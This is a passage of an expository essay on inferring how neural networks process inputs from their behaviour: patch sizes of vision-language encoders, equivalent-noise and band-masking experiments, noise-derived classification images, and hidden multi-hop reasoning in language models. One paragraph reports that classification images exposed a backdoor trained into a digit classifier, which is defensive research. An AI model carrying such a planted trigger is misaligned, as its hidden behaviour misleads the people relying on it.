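With a canvas of 448 pixels, the drops for GPT-4o were 14 pixels apart, so S/P = 448/14 = 32. The formula then predicts periods of 15, 16 and 17 pixels for canvases of 480, 512 and 544, and Hu and colleagues found these periods. The predictions matter because some of the individual tests were not decisive. On the 448-pixel canvas, a period of 21 had the same p-value as 14, since some multiples of 21, such as 42 and 84, are also multiples of 14. On the 544-pixel canvas, the p-value for 17 was only 0.01. With about 20 candidate periods, one would reach that level by chance fairly often, but it would rarely be the one predicted in advance.

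Even perfect measurements of T cannot determine P and S separately, because the formula contains only their ratio. With a canvas of 896 pixels,

P = 14, S = 448: T = 14 × 896/448 = 28

P = 16, S = 512: T = 16 × 896/512 = 28.

Changing the canvas size does not help, since both pairs give T = L/32 for every L. Both pairs are realistic. *Training a Vision Language Model as Smartphone Assistant* (2024) describes the first in an early model called Qwen-VL, and *Flash-VL 2B* (2025) presents a model with the second. Each model cuts the image into a grid of 32 by 32 patches, and the period reveals only this number. In He and colleagues' theory, the information distance between the two candidates is zero for this experiment.

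Hu and colleagues resolved the ambiguity with a different measurement. If a service resizes images to 512 pixels, an image already reduced to that width is not resized again, whereas one reduced to 448 is resized a second time. The answer to the 512-pixel version should therefore match the answer to the original more often than the answer to the 448-pixel version does. The researchers tested this on 1,200 images and counted only those where exactly one version's answer matched the original's. The 512-pixel version matched on 320 of these and the 448-pixel version on 109 (z = 10.2, where 3.1 was the threshold for significance). The 512-pixel version also did clearly better than versions at 480 and 544, while comparisons among the other three widths gave no z above 1.2. This implies S = 512 and P = 16 for GPT-4o.

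The results for InternVL 3.5 show that the extra step is necessary in practice. The model had the same periods as GPT-4o, 14 pixels on a 448-pixel canvas and 16 pixels on a 512-pixel one. Comparing the answers favoured an internal width of 448 pixels, which implies a patch width of 14.

### Checking the inferences

The Qwen models are open, so anyone can check the inferred patch widths. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives 14 pixels and *VTCBench* (2025) gives 16 for Qwen3-VL, both as inferred. For the closed models, the companies' guides for developers, Anthropic's *Vision* and a similar one by OpenAI, provide partial checks:

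| Model | Inferred from errors | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | patches of 14 pixels | patches of 14 pixels |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | patches of 16 pixels | patches of 16 pixels |
| InternVL 3.5 30B | images resized to 448 pixels | images resized to 448 pixels |
| Claude 3.7 and 4.5 | patches of 14 pixels, no fixed image size | one visual token per 28 × 28 pixels, small images not resized |
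| GPT-4.1-mini | patches of 16 pixels, no fixed image size | one patch per 32 × 32 pixels, small images not enlarged |
| GPT-4o | patches of 16 pixels, images resized to 512 pixels | cost depends on the number of 512-pixel squares, except at low detail |

The published figures for Claude and GPT-4.1-mini are twice the inferred ones. One likely reason is that some models merge patches after the encoder. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small network that combines each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token, so a token covers an area 32 pixels wide although each patch is 16 pixels wide. The sizes at which accuracy dropped also favour the smaller values. Claude's accuracy fell at 42 and 70 pixels, which are multiples of 14 but not 28, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell at 48 and 80, which are multiples of 16 but not 32. But the two guides describe how the companies count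 and charge for images, so they do not directly confirm how the encoders are designed.

### Why the drops occur

The period shows where the patch borders are, but not why models count badly when the cells line up with them. Hu and colleagues argue that this alignment hides the borders between cells. But the patches still differ in colour, so a later layer could find the borders by comparing neighbouring patches.

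Probes of open models suggest that the information needed for counting survives encoding. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the colour of every cell from the encoders of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. On a grid of 32 by 32 cells, with exactly one cell per patch, both probes were 100% accurate. Denser grids were harder, but cells that lay entirely within a patch were generally easier to read than those that straddled a border. Aligning cells with patches therefore makes their colours easier for a probe to read, even though it makes the model worse at counting them. The drops in counting accuracy probably come from how the model uses the patches, since a correct list of colours would be enough to work out the size of the grid.

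Patch borders also affect how well models read text. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) shifted images of text in two-pixel steps relative to the 16-pixel patches of DeepSeek-OCR, a model that transcribes documents. At moderately high text densities, nearly every badly transcribed image had a position where the errors almost vanished. Picking the best of many positions exaggerates the benefit, but the shifts didn't change the size of the letters, so a simple size limit can't explain the recovery.

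### Why the patch width was identifiable

Hu and colleagues could assume that the encoders use equal square patches, as most do, so the only unknown for models that keep the original image size was the patch size. Each possible patch size predicts drops at a different series of widths. Few other mechanisms would produce drops at 14, 28 and 42 pixels on one canvas and move them to 16, 32 and 48 on another. Without prior knowledge of patches, they might have inferred from the same data that something samples the image at regular intervals, but not what it was.

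The method also assumes that the service does not crop the image and that it keeps square images square. If a service crops according to content or varies the resizing at random, there may be no stable period, and Hu and colleagues say that the parameters should then be considered unidentifiable. Even a successful measurement gives the dimensions of a component and reveals little about the functional steps that follow.

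### When size makes no difference

A response that doesn't change with the size of the stimulus is much harder to interpret. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open models to estimate the real dimensions, in centimetres, of objects in photographs. In one experiment, they cut out the object, placed it on a grey background and enlarged it by a factor of 1.4 without changing the size of the canvas. A model that converts width in the image directly into centimetres should increase its estimate by 40%. The median ratio of new to old estimates was 1.00 for all 12 models.

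They also reduced the objects to 0.6 of their original size. The median ratio was again 1.00 for eight models, and the lowest was 0.80. But individual estimates sometimes changed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a smaller estimate for 42% of the reduced objects, and its accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points.

Meivar and colleagues note that several mechanisms could explain the insensitivity to enlargement. A model might recognise a mug and answer with the usual height of a mug, whatever its size in the picture. Or the encoder might convert the object to a standard scale before the language model receives it. Ordinary resizing of the whole image would not do this, because the enlarged object would still fill more of the canvas.

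Other results in the study make the first explanation more plausible. Showing a different object in place of the one in the question reduced accuracy for eight of the 12 models, by as much as 20.3 points, so these models use the object's identity. And ChatGPT 5.5, which received only the questions and no images, came within 10% of the true size more often than any of the open models did with the photographs (36.9% against at most 30.8%), so general knowledge about objects evidently helps a lot in this task. But neither result shows what happens to apparent size inside the models. An experimenter could test this by asking a model how much of the picture's width the object fills. If the model can answer, its encoder has not discarded apparent size, but if it can't, the cause remains open.

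### Resolving a letter and judging its direction

Opticians' charts vary letter size for another reason, to find the smallest letter a person can make out. On a tumbling-E chart, the person says which way each E points. This requires both resolving the letter and judging its orientation, and a model could fail at either.

Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, gave these charts to Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini through their chat apps. Each chart had 61 Es in 11 rows of decreasing size, and on four of the charts all the Es pointed the same way. On those four, Claude in its fast mode gave a single direction for the whole chart every time. It got every E right on the chart where they pointed down and every E wrong, including the largest, on the chart where they pointed up. If resolution were the main difficulty, errors should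 have been concentrated in the lower rows and similar for all four directions.

A model that looked only at the top rows and repeated its answer for the rest could get a chart right without resolving the small letters. Claude largely did not do this, since it was 98.7% accurate on the mixed charts, where the direction varied from letter to letter. Wasif and colleagues did not report accuracy by row, so they did not measure a size limit, but the errors on the upward chart clearly have a cause other than letter size.

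That cause may lie partly outside the network. In an earlier test through the developer interface, Claude read the upward chart perfectly when the prompt explained how to determine the direction, but the same explanation did not help in the chat app. The app and the interface may differ in how they prepare images, in their hidden instructions and in the model version they use. Heavier shrinking of images in the app could explain a drop in accuracy on every chart, but it is hard to see why it would affect only the Es that pointed up.

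## Adding noise to the stimulus

Experimenters can add random noise to an image, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, and measure how much it takes to disrupt the network's answer. The idea comes from electrical engineering. An amplifier hisses a little even when nothing is connected to it, and extra hiss at the input makes no audible difference until it is about as strong as the amplifier's own. Vision researchers use the same principle to estimate the noise inside a person's visual system. They also use noise to find out which scales and parts of an image a person relies on. These methods work with black-box access, but the results are harder to interpret for a network with no internal random noise.

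### Equivalent noise

Suppose a person looks at two displays and has to say which of them contains a faint striped pattern. The experimenter adjusts the contrast until the person is right 76% of the time. Squaring this contrast at every point and adding up the results gives the threshold energy, E. Legge, Kersten and Burgess (1987), in *Contrast discrimination in noise*, describe how E rises in a straight line with the strength of the added noise, N:

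E = k(N + Neq).

Neq is the equivalent noise. A person with an Neq of 1 performs as if every display contained one extra unit of noise. The slope, k, depends on how well the person uses the information in the display. An ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of every point in the image, has a k of 1 at this threshold, and a real observer's efficiency is 1/k.

A threshold without noise gives only the product of k and Neq, but a second threshold in strong noise separates them. Suppose Anna and Ben both have a threshold energy of 2 on a plain screen. With noise of strength 4, Anna's threshold rises to 10 and Ben's to 6. Then

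Anna: k = (10 − 2)/4 = 2, Neq = 2/2 = 1

Ben: k = (6 − 2)/4 = 1, Neq = 2/1 = 2.

Anna has an efficiency of 50%, while Ben uses the information perfectly but has twice as much equivalent noise. The plain screen did not reveal this difference because their thresholds on it were equal.

In *Why use noise?*, Pelli and Farell (1999) recommend noise that at least doubles the threshold. They also show why it is useful to separate Neq from efficiency. When people had to detect a letter instead of identifying it, Neq stayed about the same but efficiency was only a tenth as high. Moving the letter away from the centre of gaze changed Neq but not efficiency. This is the pattern Sternberg requires of separately modifiable processes, although the two factors multiply instead of adding.

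The method assumes that the observer's response grows in proportion to contrast and that internal noise simply adds to it. Baldwin, Baker and Hess (2016), in *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?*, found a case in which this assumption misleads. People are less sensitive to fine stripes than to coarse ones, and the equivalent-noise analysis attributed this to more internal noise. But the researchers also asked the same five people to detect an increase in the contrast of stripes that were already present. These results pointed to a weaker response to fine stripes instead. In their model, the response to contrast c is

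f(c) = c^p / (z + c^q),

where p, q and z are constants. For very faint stripes, c^q is negligible compared with z, so doubling z halves the response. That makes the stripes exactly as hard to detect as doubling the standard deviation of the internal noise would.

Efficiency is also ambiguous, because *Modelling stochastic resonance in humans* (2017) shows that lapses of attention can lower it. A vision-language model that occasionally misunderstands the question might therefore seem to make poor use of the image. A straight line also doesn't prove that the processing is linear. Klein and Levi, in *Stochastic model for detection of signals in noise*, describe a theorem by Birdsall that strong external noise can make a nonlinear system behave like a linear one.

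### Equivalent noise in a network that has none

*Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time* (Kumbhar, Sizikova and colleagues, 2020) estimated the equivalent noise of a version of MSDNet, an early-exit classifier, on small grey photographs of ten kinds of objects. The network made errors even on clean photographs. Added noise had little effect until its standard deviation reached about 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. For the one person tested at several noise levels, that threshold was about 0.04.

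A standard network has no random internal noise, although an amplifier with these figures would have far more of it than the person. Vision researchers test for internal noise in people by repeating a series of noisy images exactly and counting how often the answers agree. A network without random noise would score 100% on this test whatever its Neq.

The network's equivalent noise must therefore come from errors that are fixed for each image but differ between images. Suppose a network misjudges the evidence in each photograph by a fixed amount, and these amounts have a variance of 4 across photographs. External noise with a variance of 1 raises the total only to 5, so accuracy hardly changes. Noise with a variance of 16 raises it to 20 and lowers accuracy much more. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the accuracy curve is the same as for a network with random internal noise of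 variance 4. For a network, Neq is the level at which external noise starts to matter compared with all other sources of error, including ambiguous photographs and poorly learned categories.

Tolerance of noise may also depend heavily on training. Kumbhar and colleagues had included noisy images in the network's training, and the network was then as accurate with noise of 0.75 as the person was with 0.06. In terms of variance, the person's efficiency was (0.06/0.75)², or about 0.6% of the network's. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, found the opposite ranking with three standard pre-trained networks. Moderate noise reduced the accuracy of one of them, VGG-16, from 89.9% to 44.0%, while people's accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 75.1%. The two studies used different pictures and viewing conditions, so training may not be the whole explanation,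 but the difference in noise tolerance between people and networks is clearly not fixed.

Errors need a closer look when the noise is strong. In the same experiment, two of the networks answered "bottle" to nearly every picture at high noise levels. Their accuracy at these levels is almost no evidence of how they process the other 15 categories, and a threshold measured in this range would mostly reflect a default answer.

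### Noise in one band of frequencies

White noise disturbs both coarse and fine detail. To find out which scale matters, researchers restrict the noise to a range of spatial frequencies, a method called critical-band masking. Spatial frequency is the number of light–dark cycles that fit across an image. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine detail. If weak noise in one range ruins recognition while much stronger noise in another has no effect, recognition seems to rely on the first range.

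In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues used this method on 14 people and 76 networks. They converted photographs to grey and reduced their contrast to 20%, so that strong noise would not push pixels beyond black or white. They then added noise at four strengths in each of seven frequency bands. The people and networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. For each band, the researchers estimated the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. A bell curve fitted to these thresholds describes the observer's channel, and the curve's width at half its height is the channel's bandwidth.

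The human channel was 1.00 octave wide (an octave is a doubling of frequency), and people were most sensitive to noise at roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' channels ranged from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for a network with adversarial training, which adds small, deliberately misleading changes to the training images. The noise bands were an octave apart, and a bell curve one octave wide falls to a sixteenth of its height one octave from its peak. The human figure therefore depends mainly on one or two bands and can't be accurate to a hundredth of an octave. But all 76 networks had wider channels than people, and the difference is large.

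In human vision, researchers interpret the channel as an actual filter, partly because they find a similar width for letters and simple stripes. The same interpretation is riskier for networks. A channel four octaves wide could come from one broad filter, or from four narrow filters whose outputs a later stage combines. Noise could also disrupt a network at frequencies it doesn't need, for example by activating units that respond to texture. Removing a band from the image tests more directly whether the network needs that band. Subramanian and colleagues note that adding noise and removing a band give different results even in people.

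### Frequency reliance and robustness

Subramanian and colleagues also found that stronger adversarial training made networks more robust (small misleading changes fooled them less often) but widened their channels further. The channel's width, centre and height together explained 66% of the variation in robustness among these networks. The researchers suggested that narrowing a network's channel towards the human one might nevertheless make it more robust.

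*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related idea in networks trained to represent images similarly to particular areas of the human visual cortex. To measure reliance on each frequency band, the researchers calculated the small changes to an image that would most disrupt each network and analysed which frequencies these changes contained. This method requires access to the network's internals, and its results may differ from those of masking. Networks that relied more on the human channel were more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

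They then trained new networks to rely on this channel by scrambling the structure at all other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. These networks did rely more on the channel, but they were less robust than ordinary networks. Training networks to favour low frequencies instead improved robustness only modestly at best, and training them to favour both ranges reduced it again. Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequency reliance is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations.

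Few behavioural experiments will ever find a correlation as high as 0.98. If even that correlation was misleading here, a match between a network's frequency profile and some other behaviour is not enough to show that the same stage produces both. Shao and colleagues could test the causal claim only because they could retrain the networks.

### Templates from random noise

Noise can also show where in an image the evidence for an answer lies. Suppose that a network has to answer "1" or "7" to thousands of images of pure noise. By chance, some of these images are slightly brighter where a 7 has its horizontal bar, and the network may be more likely to answer "7" to them. The experimenter averages the noise separately for each answer and subtracts:

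template = average noise for "7" − average noise for "1".

Pixels with no influence average out to about zero, while those that favour "7" come out bright. The result is called a classification image.

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, gave a million such images to a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, and used only its answers. The average images for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognise, although each image given to the network was only noise. The method could also reveal tampering. When they trained a network to read any 0 with a small mark in the corner as a 1, the position of the mark stood out in its classification images.

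Borji and Lin used the templates as a classifier to measure how much they captured. They multiplied each test digit by each template, pixel by pixel, and chose the digit whose template gave the largest total. This was right 25.8% of the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the templates contained some of what the network had learned, but far from all of it.

Part of the shortfall comes from the procedure. Borji and Lin also analysed logistic regression, a classifier that has just one set of pixel weights for each digit, and it was 92.5% accurate. Its actual weights, used as templates, were 83.8% accurate, but the templates recovered from noise were only 47.6% accurate. So averaging noise recovered the templates imperfectly even when a single template per digit was the correct description.

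Networks with several layers pose a more fundamental problem, because there may be no template to find. For example, a network might receive two pixels, each 1 or −1, and answer "edge" if they differ. One unit could detect (1, −1), another (−1, 1), and a unit in the next layer could respond when either is active. The two images with an edge average to (0, 0), and so do the two without one, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The estimated template is therefore blank, even though the answer depends on both pixels.

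Multiplying the two pixels before averaging solves this problem, since the product is always −1 for "edge" and 1 otherwise. Borji and Lin mention such a method but did not apply it. The number of products to compute grows quickly. Their digit images had 784 pixels, which form about 307,000 pairs, and a deeper network may depend on combinations of many more than two pixels. Even a complete list of the pairs that matter would not show in which layer the network combines them.

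Photographs make the problem worse because objects appear in different places and poses. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, templates from the best network tested were right 0.18% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The researchers had reduced the size of the noise images to save computing time, which may have hurt the result. A more basic problem was that the network assigned none of the million noise images to 564 of the categories, so the researchers could not compute templates for them.

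### Contrast sensitivity and the wording of the question

In the experiments so far, noise interfered with something else. It can also be the pattern that the observer has to detect. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed eight open vision-language models images of noise filtered to one spatial frequency and asked whether a pattern was present. They raised the contrast in small steps and fitted the proportion of "yes" answers with

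P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β),

where α sets the position of the curve and β its steepness. The contrast at which P reaches 50% is the threshold, and sensitivity is its inverse, so a threshold of 0.02 means a sensitivity of 50. Repeating this at several frequencies gives a contrast sensitivity function.

For people, this function peaks at about 4 to 6 cycles per degree of visual angle. Some models also peaked at intermediate frequencies, while others had flat or steadily changing curves. The correlation with the human curve was 0.86 for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL but only 0.31 for the 7-billion version. None of the models matched human sensitivity in both shape and overall level.

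The researchers asked the question in 25 ways, and for some models, especially the InternVL2.5 family, the answers depended strongly on the wording. LLaVA-1.5 was more consistent. Some of this variation may be reasonable, because the questions differed in meaning. For example, a careful person looking at filtered noise might well give different answers to "Is there a design on the image?" and "Is there a noise on the image?" Consistency is not always a good sign either, since a model that answers "yes" to everything is consistent.

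A greater tendency to answer "yes" also lowers a model's estimated threshold, even if the model distinguishes patterned images from blank ones no better than before. This happens because the fitted formula assumes that the model never reports a pattern at zero contrast. Asking which of two images contains the pattern would reduce this problem, as it does in experiments with people.

However, the curves seem to reflect more than wording. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also disturbed ordinary photographs in one frequency band at a time, keeping the total change to the pixels constant across bands, and measured how well two InternVL3 models classified them. Accuracy fell most when they added noise at the frequencies to which the model was most sensitive or removed those frequencies, which a preference for saying "yes" would not predict.

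### Where the noise enters

None of these measurements directly shows at which stage noise limits performance. To see why, suppose that an observer multiplies the input by a factor g, and that noise enters both before and after this step. Dividing the later noise by g expresses it on the scale of the input, so

Neq = V(early) + V(late)/g²,

where V is the variance of each noise. If g is 2, an observer with an early variance of 1 and a late variance of 12 has an Neq of 1 + 12/4 = 4. So does an observer with an early variance of 4 and no late noise. If all the noise follows a normal distribution, the two perform identically at every level of external noise, and more trials don't help.

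Malo, Esteve-Taboada and colleagues show in *Estimating the contribution of early and late noise in vision* (2020) that nonlinear processing can make it possible to tell the two observers apart. In human vision, responses level off at high contrast, which amounts to a smaller g. If g falls from 2 to 1 in the example, Neq rises to 13 for the observer with late noise and remains 4 for the other. Their method requires strong external noise in some of the images if it uses only thresholds, but it works without external noise if it uses full curves of accuracy against stimulus strength.

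Both versions require the experimenter to choose a model of the processing in advance. Malo and colleagues assumed a set of filters followed by a response that levels off, and their estimate of early noise was much lower than a detailed model of the retina predicts. They note that this is consistent with early vision reducing retinal noise. But an error in the assumed filters or responses could also produce this discrepancy, and behaviour alone would not show which explanation is right. The argument that internal noise can reveal the order of stages has the same weakness.

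With artificial networks, researchers can check this by adding noise at a layer of their choice. Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026) did so in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, using small networks that recognised handwritten digits. They were studying how analogue hardware would cope with noise, but their results also bear on whether accuracy could reveal where noise enters. In a network with three hidden layers, accuracy followed a similar curve whichever hidden layer received the noise, barely changing at first and then falling steeply as the noise grew stronger. Noise in the earliest layer did the most damage because the later weights amplified it.

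If the experimenter doesn't know how strong the noise is, weak noise in an early layer can therefore look much like stronger noise in a late one. Earlier noise also doesn't always do more damage. It did when the noise entered after each unit's activation function, the nonlinear step that turns the unit's summed inputs into its output. When constant-strength noise entered before this step, the layers ranked differently by damage. The curves were similar but not identical, so very precise data might still separate some locations, though Maksimov and colleagues did not test this.

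By themselves, noise methods describe the sensitivity of the whole system. They can help locate a stage when combined with a manipulation that acts at a known point. Pelli and Farell describe an example from human vision. For small letters, equivalent noise was inversely proportional to screen brightness, as expected if it came from random variation in the light reaching the eye. For large letters, it came from the visual cortex, after the signals from the two eyes had combined.

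The wording of a question can play a similar role for a vision-language model. The image encoder usually receives only the image, so if a different wording changes the contrast threshold for the same images, the change must arise after the encoder, in the language model. This inference is fairly secure, but it relies on knowing how engineers connected the components, which we could not have learned from adding noise.

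## Counting hidden steps in language models

Some questions require steps in a fixed order. To name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, one must first find the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. If a language model answers without first producing reasoning tokens, both steps have to happen inside the network, and the second has to use the result of the first. Researchers call each fact in such a chain a hop. The number of hops a model can complete might therefore indicate how many successive steps fit into a forward pass.

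Strictly speaking, only a one-token answer tests a single pass, as *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out.

### Other ways to get the right answer

A correct answer to the Olympics question is weak evidence of two steps, because a model could also reach it in these ways:

- It has learned from texts that mention both Johansson and the United States that the two belong together, and never uses the year.
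- It ignores Johansson and guesses the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.
- It uses a different fact about her. She was born in the United States, so naming her country of birth gives the right answer for the wrong reason.
- It writes "1984, United States", which moves the first step into the output.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to exclude all of these. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose starting point and answer never appeared in the same document. They also asked each question without the person's name and dropped it if the model still got it right. They counted only questions for which the model knew both facts separately. Without these precautions, the success rate was about three times as high. In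 an older set of questions, 85% of the starting points appeared together with the answer in a public training corpus.

Under these conditions, GPT-4o got 7.6% of the questions right when it had to answer immediately and 92.8% when it could write out its steps. The first figure is low mostly because the intermediate answer was a year in about 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o got only 5.7% of those right. It got 84.5% right when the intermediate answer was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located. Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about countries appear together more often in training data.

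In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided memorised pairs by inventing the facts. They trained four models on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", always in separate documents, and then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models could recall the individual facts and usually answered correctly if they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance if they didn't.

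The result changed when only the first fact was invented. In one set of facts, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B the favourite programming languages of fictional people, then asked who had created a person's favourite language. Across 17 such sets, the model answered correctly about 20% of the time on average. It could state the second, real fact in only about 65% of cases, so it combined the two facts in roughly three out of ten cases where it could state both. This is strong evidence that a network can chain two facts internally, because no training text could have linked a fictional person to the answer. The first experiment alone would therefore have been misleading.

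### Longer chains in 2026

Newer models can link more facts without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, linked real facts through numbers, as in "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + (atomic number of Rubidium))?" Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. On two-hop questions, GPT-4 scored 9.7%, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 34% on three hops, but no model did much better than chance on four. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt supplied the start of its answer and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

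The same study used two types of question to separate facts that a model can look up in parallel from facts that it has to look up in order. When asked for the sum of two numerical facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89.0% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time. When asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, their accuracy fell to 36.0% and 7.3%, respectively. The mix of facts differed slightly between the two sets of questions, but the drops are so large that the extra lookup after the addition must account for most of them.

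How many hops a model can complete also depends on whether it recalls the facts from memory or reads them in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) gave open models chains of real facts and counted only chains in which the model knew every link. With reasoning off, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron completed 37–64% of two-hop chains from memory and at most 12% of chains with four or more hops. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains, they completed all two-hop chains and at least 94% of three-hop chains.

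But the same models did badly on another two-hop task with all its facts in the prompt. They received a list of connections among 50 to 60 points and had to name a point exactly two connections away from a given one. They were right 9–40% of the time, although they could almost always name a direct neighbour. This task also requires checking that no shorter path exists, and the hop count does not include that check. So one hop in a question does not necessarily correspond to one step in the network's processing.

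The longest chains so far come from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, a post from September 2026, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 questions and checked that neither model used any reasoning tokens. One question starts from a city, asks for the inventor after whom its airport is named, counts the letters in his surname and asks for the element with that atomic number. Subramani then described the city more and more indirectly:

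| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four to five hops and Sol's at two to three. Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 runs of one question, so it measures how reliably a model answers that question, not how often it can answer chains of that length. With 50 runs, the difference between 70% and 62% is too small to be meaningful. Few airports are named after inventors, so Astra might get from "Danube" and "inventor" to the surname without identifying the capital.

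### Looking for the intermediate answer

On open models, researchers can check whether the intermediate answer appears inside the model. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The prompt does not name the singer, Stevie Wonder. They applied a version of the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and measured the probability of his name. In about 70% of cases, this probability was higher than when the prompt mentioned a different song, such as "Thriller".

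To test the second hop, they altered the activations to make the name more prominent. In about 60% of cases, this brought the model's answer closer to the one it gave when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases. That is more than the 25% expected if each were a coin toss, but close to the 42% expected if the effects were independent and occurred at their observed rates of 70% and 60%. The evidence is stronger for some types of question. For up to 23% of types, both effects occurred in more than 80% of cases.

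Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found in *Hopping Too Late* that models identify the intermediate answer in early layers and begin the second hop in later ones. This could explain some failures. If the model stores the second fact in layer 10 but does not identify the singer until layer 20, it can no longer retrieve that fact.

Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by training the first invented fact into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second into higher ones, but the model still failed. If order were the only problem, about half of the chains should have worked even without this intervention, because randomly placed facts would be in the right order half of the time. They suggest instead that a network may produce a name as an answer in a form unsuitable for looking up another fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also cites evidence that later layers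 often fail to use a correctly retrieved intermediate answer.

Internal and behavioural evidence agree quite well about which questions a model answers in two steps. The 2024 study of shortcuts found the intermediate answer inside Mistral 7B more often when it was a country than when it was a year, and models also answered the country questions best. The evidence about the order of the steps is less settled, and *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether successive hops occupy successive groups of layers.

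Behaviour is least informative when a network has two routes to the same answer. According to Balesni and colleagues, a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found both a two-hop circuit and a shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Questions that rule out shortcuts can show that the two-hop circuit exists, but not how much the model relies on it for ordinary questions, where both routes are available.

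### What a correct answer implies about depth

If a task provably requires a certain number of layers, a model that reliably solves new cases must have at least that many. Peng and colleagues proved a result of this kind in a 2024 paper cited by the study of shortcuts. Suppose a prompt contains two tables, one listing a friend for each of n people and the other listing which of n cities each friend lives in. The model is asked where Anna's friend lives.

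In a network with only one layer, the final position has to collect information about the cities before it knows who the friend is. What it collects must therefore be enough to answer the question for every possible friend. A table of n cities contains n log₂ n bits. If the layer has H attention heads, and each returns d numbers with a precision of p bits, at most H(d + 1)p bits can get through. (The extra number is needed to normalise the attention weights.) The layer must make mistakes if

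n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p.

With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the right-hand side is 66,048 bits. A table with 6,000 entries contains about 75,300 bits, so no single layer of this size can answer every such question. With two layers, the first can identify the friend and the second can look up the city.

The theorem assumes that the entries can be arbitrary, that the prompt contains both tables and that the numbers have limited precision. Even when these assumptions hold, success implies only that the model has at least two layers, which is already clear for a model with 80.

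This minimum number of layers can grow more slowly than the number of hops. If the prompt contains all the links of an eight-hop chain, a network can combine neighbouring links in parallel, reducing eight links to four, then two, then one, in three rounds instead of eight steps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough for the related problems of tracking the state of a finite-state machine and deciding whether two points in a graph are connected.

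A model that recalls facts from its weights may not be able to do this, because it must know which entity to look up next. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models on chains of two to four hops. They found that the number of layers required grew in proportion to the number of hops, while the training data required grew exponentially. They also give a theoretical reason for the growth in layers.

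### Why failure proves little

A model may have enough layers and still fail because training never taught it to use them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. Each model was then given three people's birth years, told that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked when one of the second three was born. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Size alone cannot explain the failure, because Llama 3 8B, which is about as large as the biggest of these models, could answer some two-hop questions in Balesni and colleagues' study when the facts were in the prompt.

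Greenblatt's results suggest the same. Placing the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. The numbers contain no useful information, but they give the model more positions at which to work in parallel. In an ordinary transformer, they do not add sequential steps between question and answer, because information within the prompt can only move up through the layers. If Gemini is built this way, something other than the number of layers was limiting it on the questions it got right only with the added numbers.

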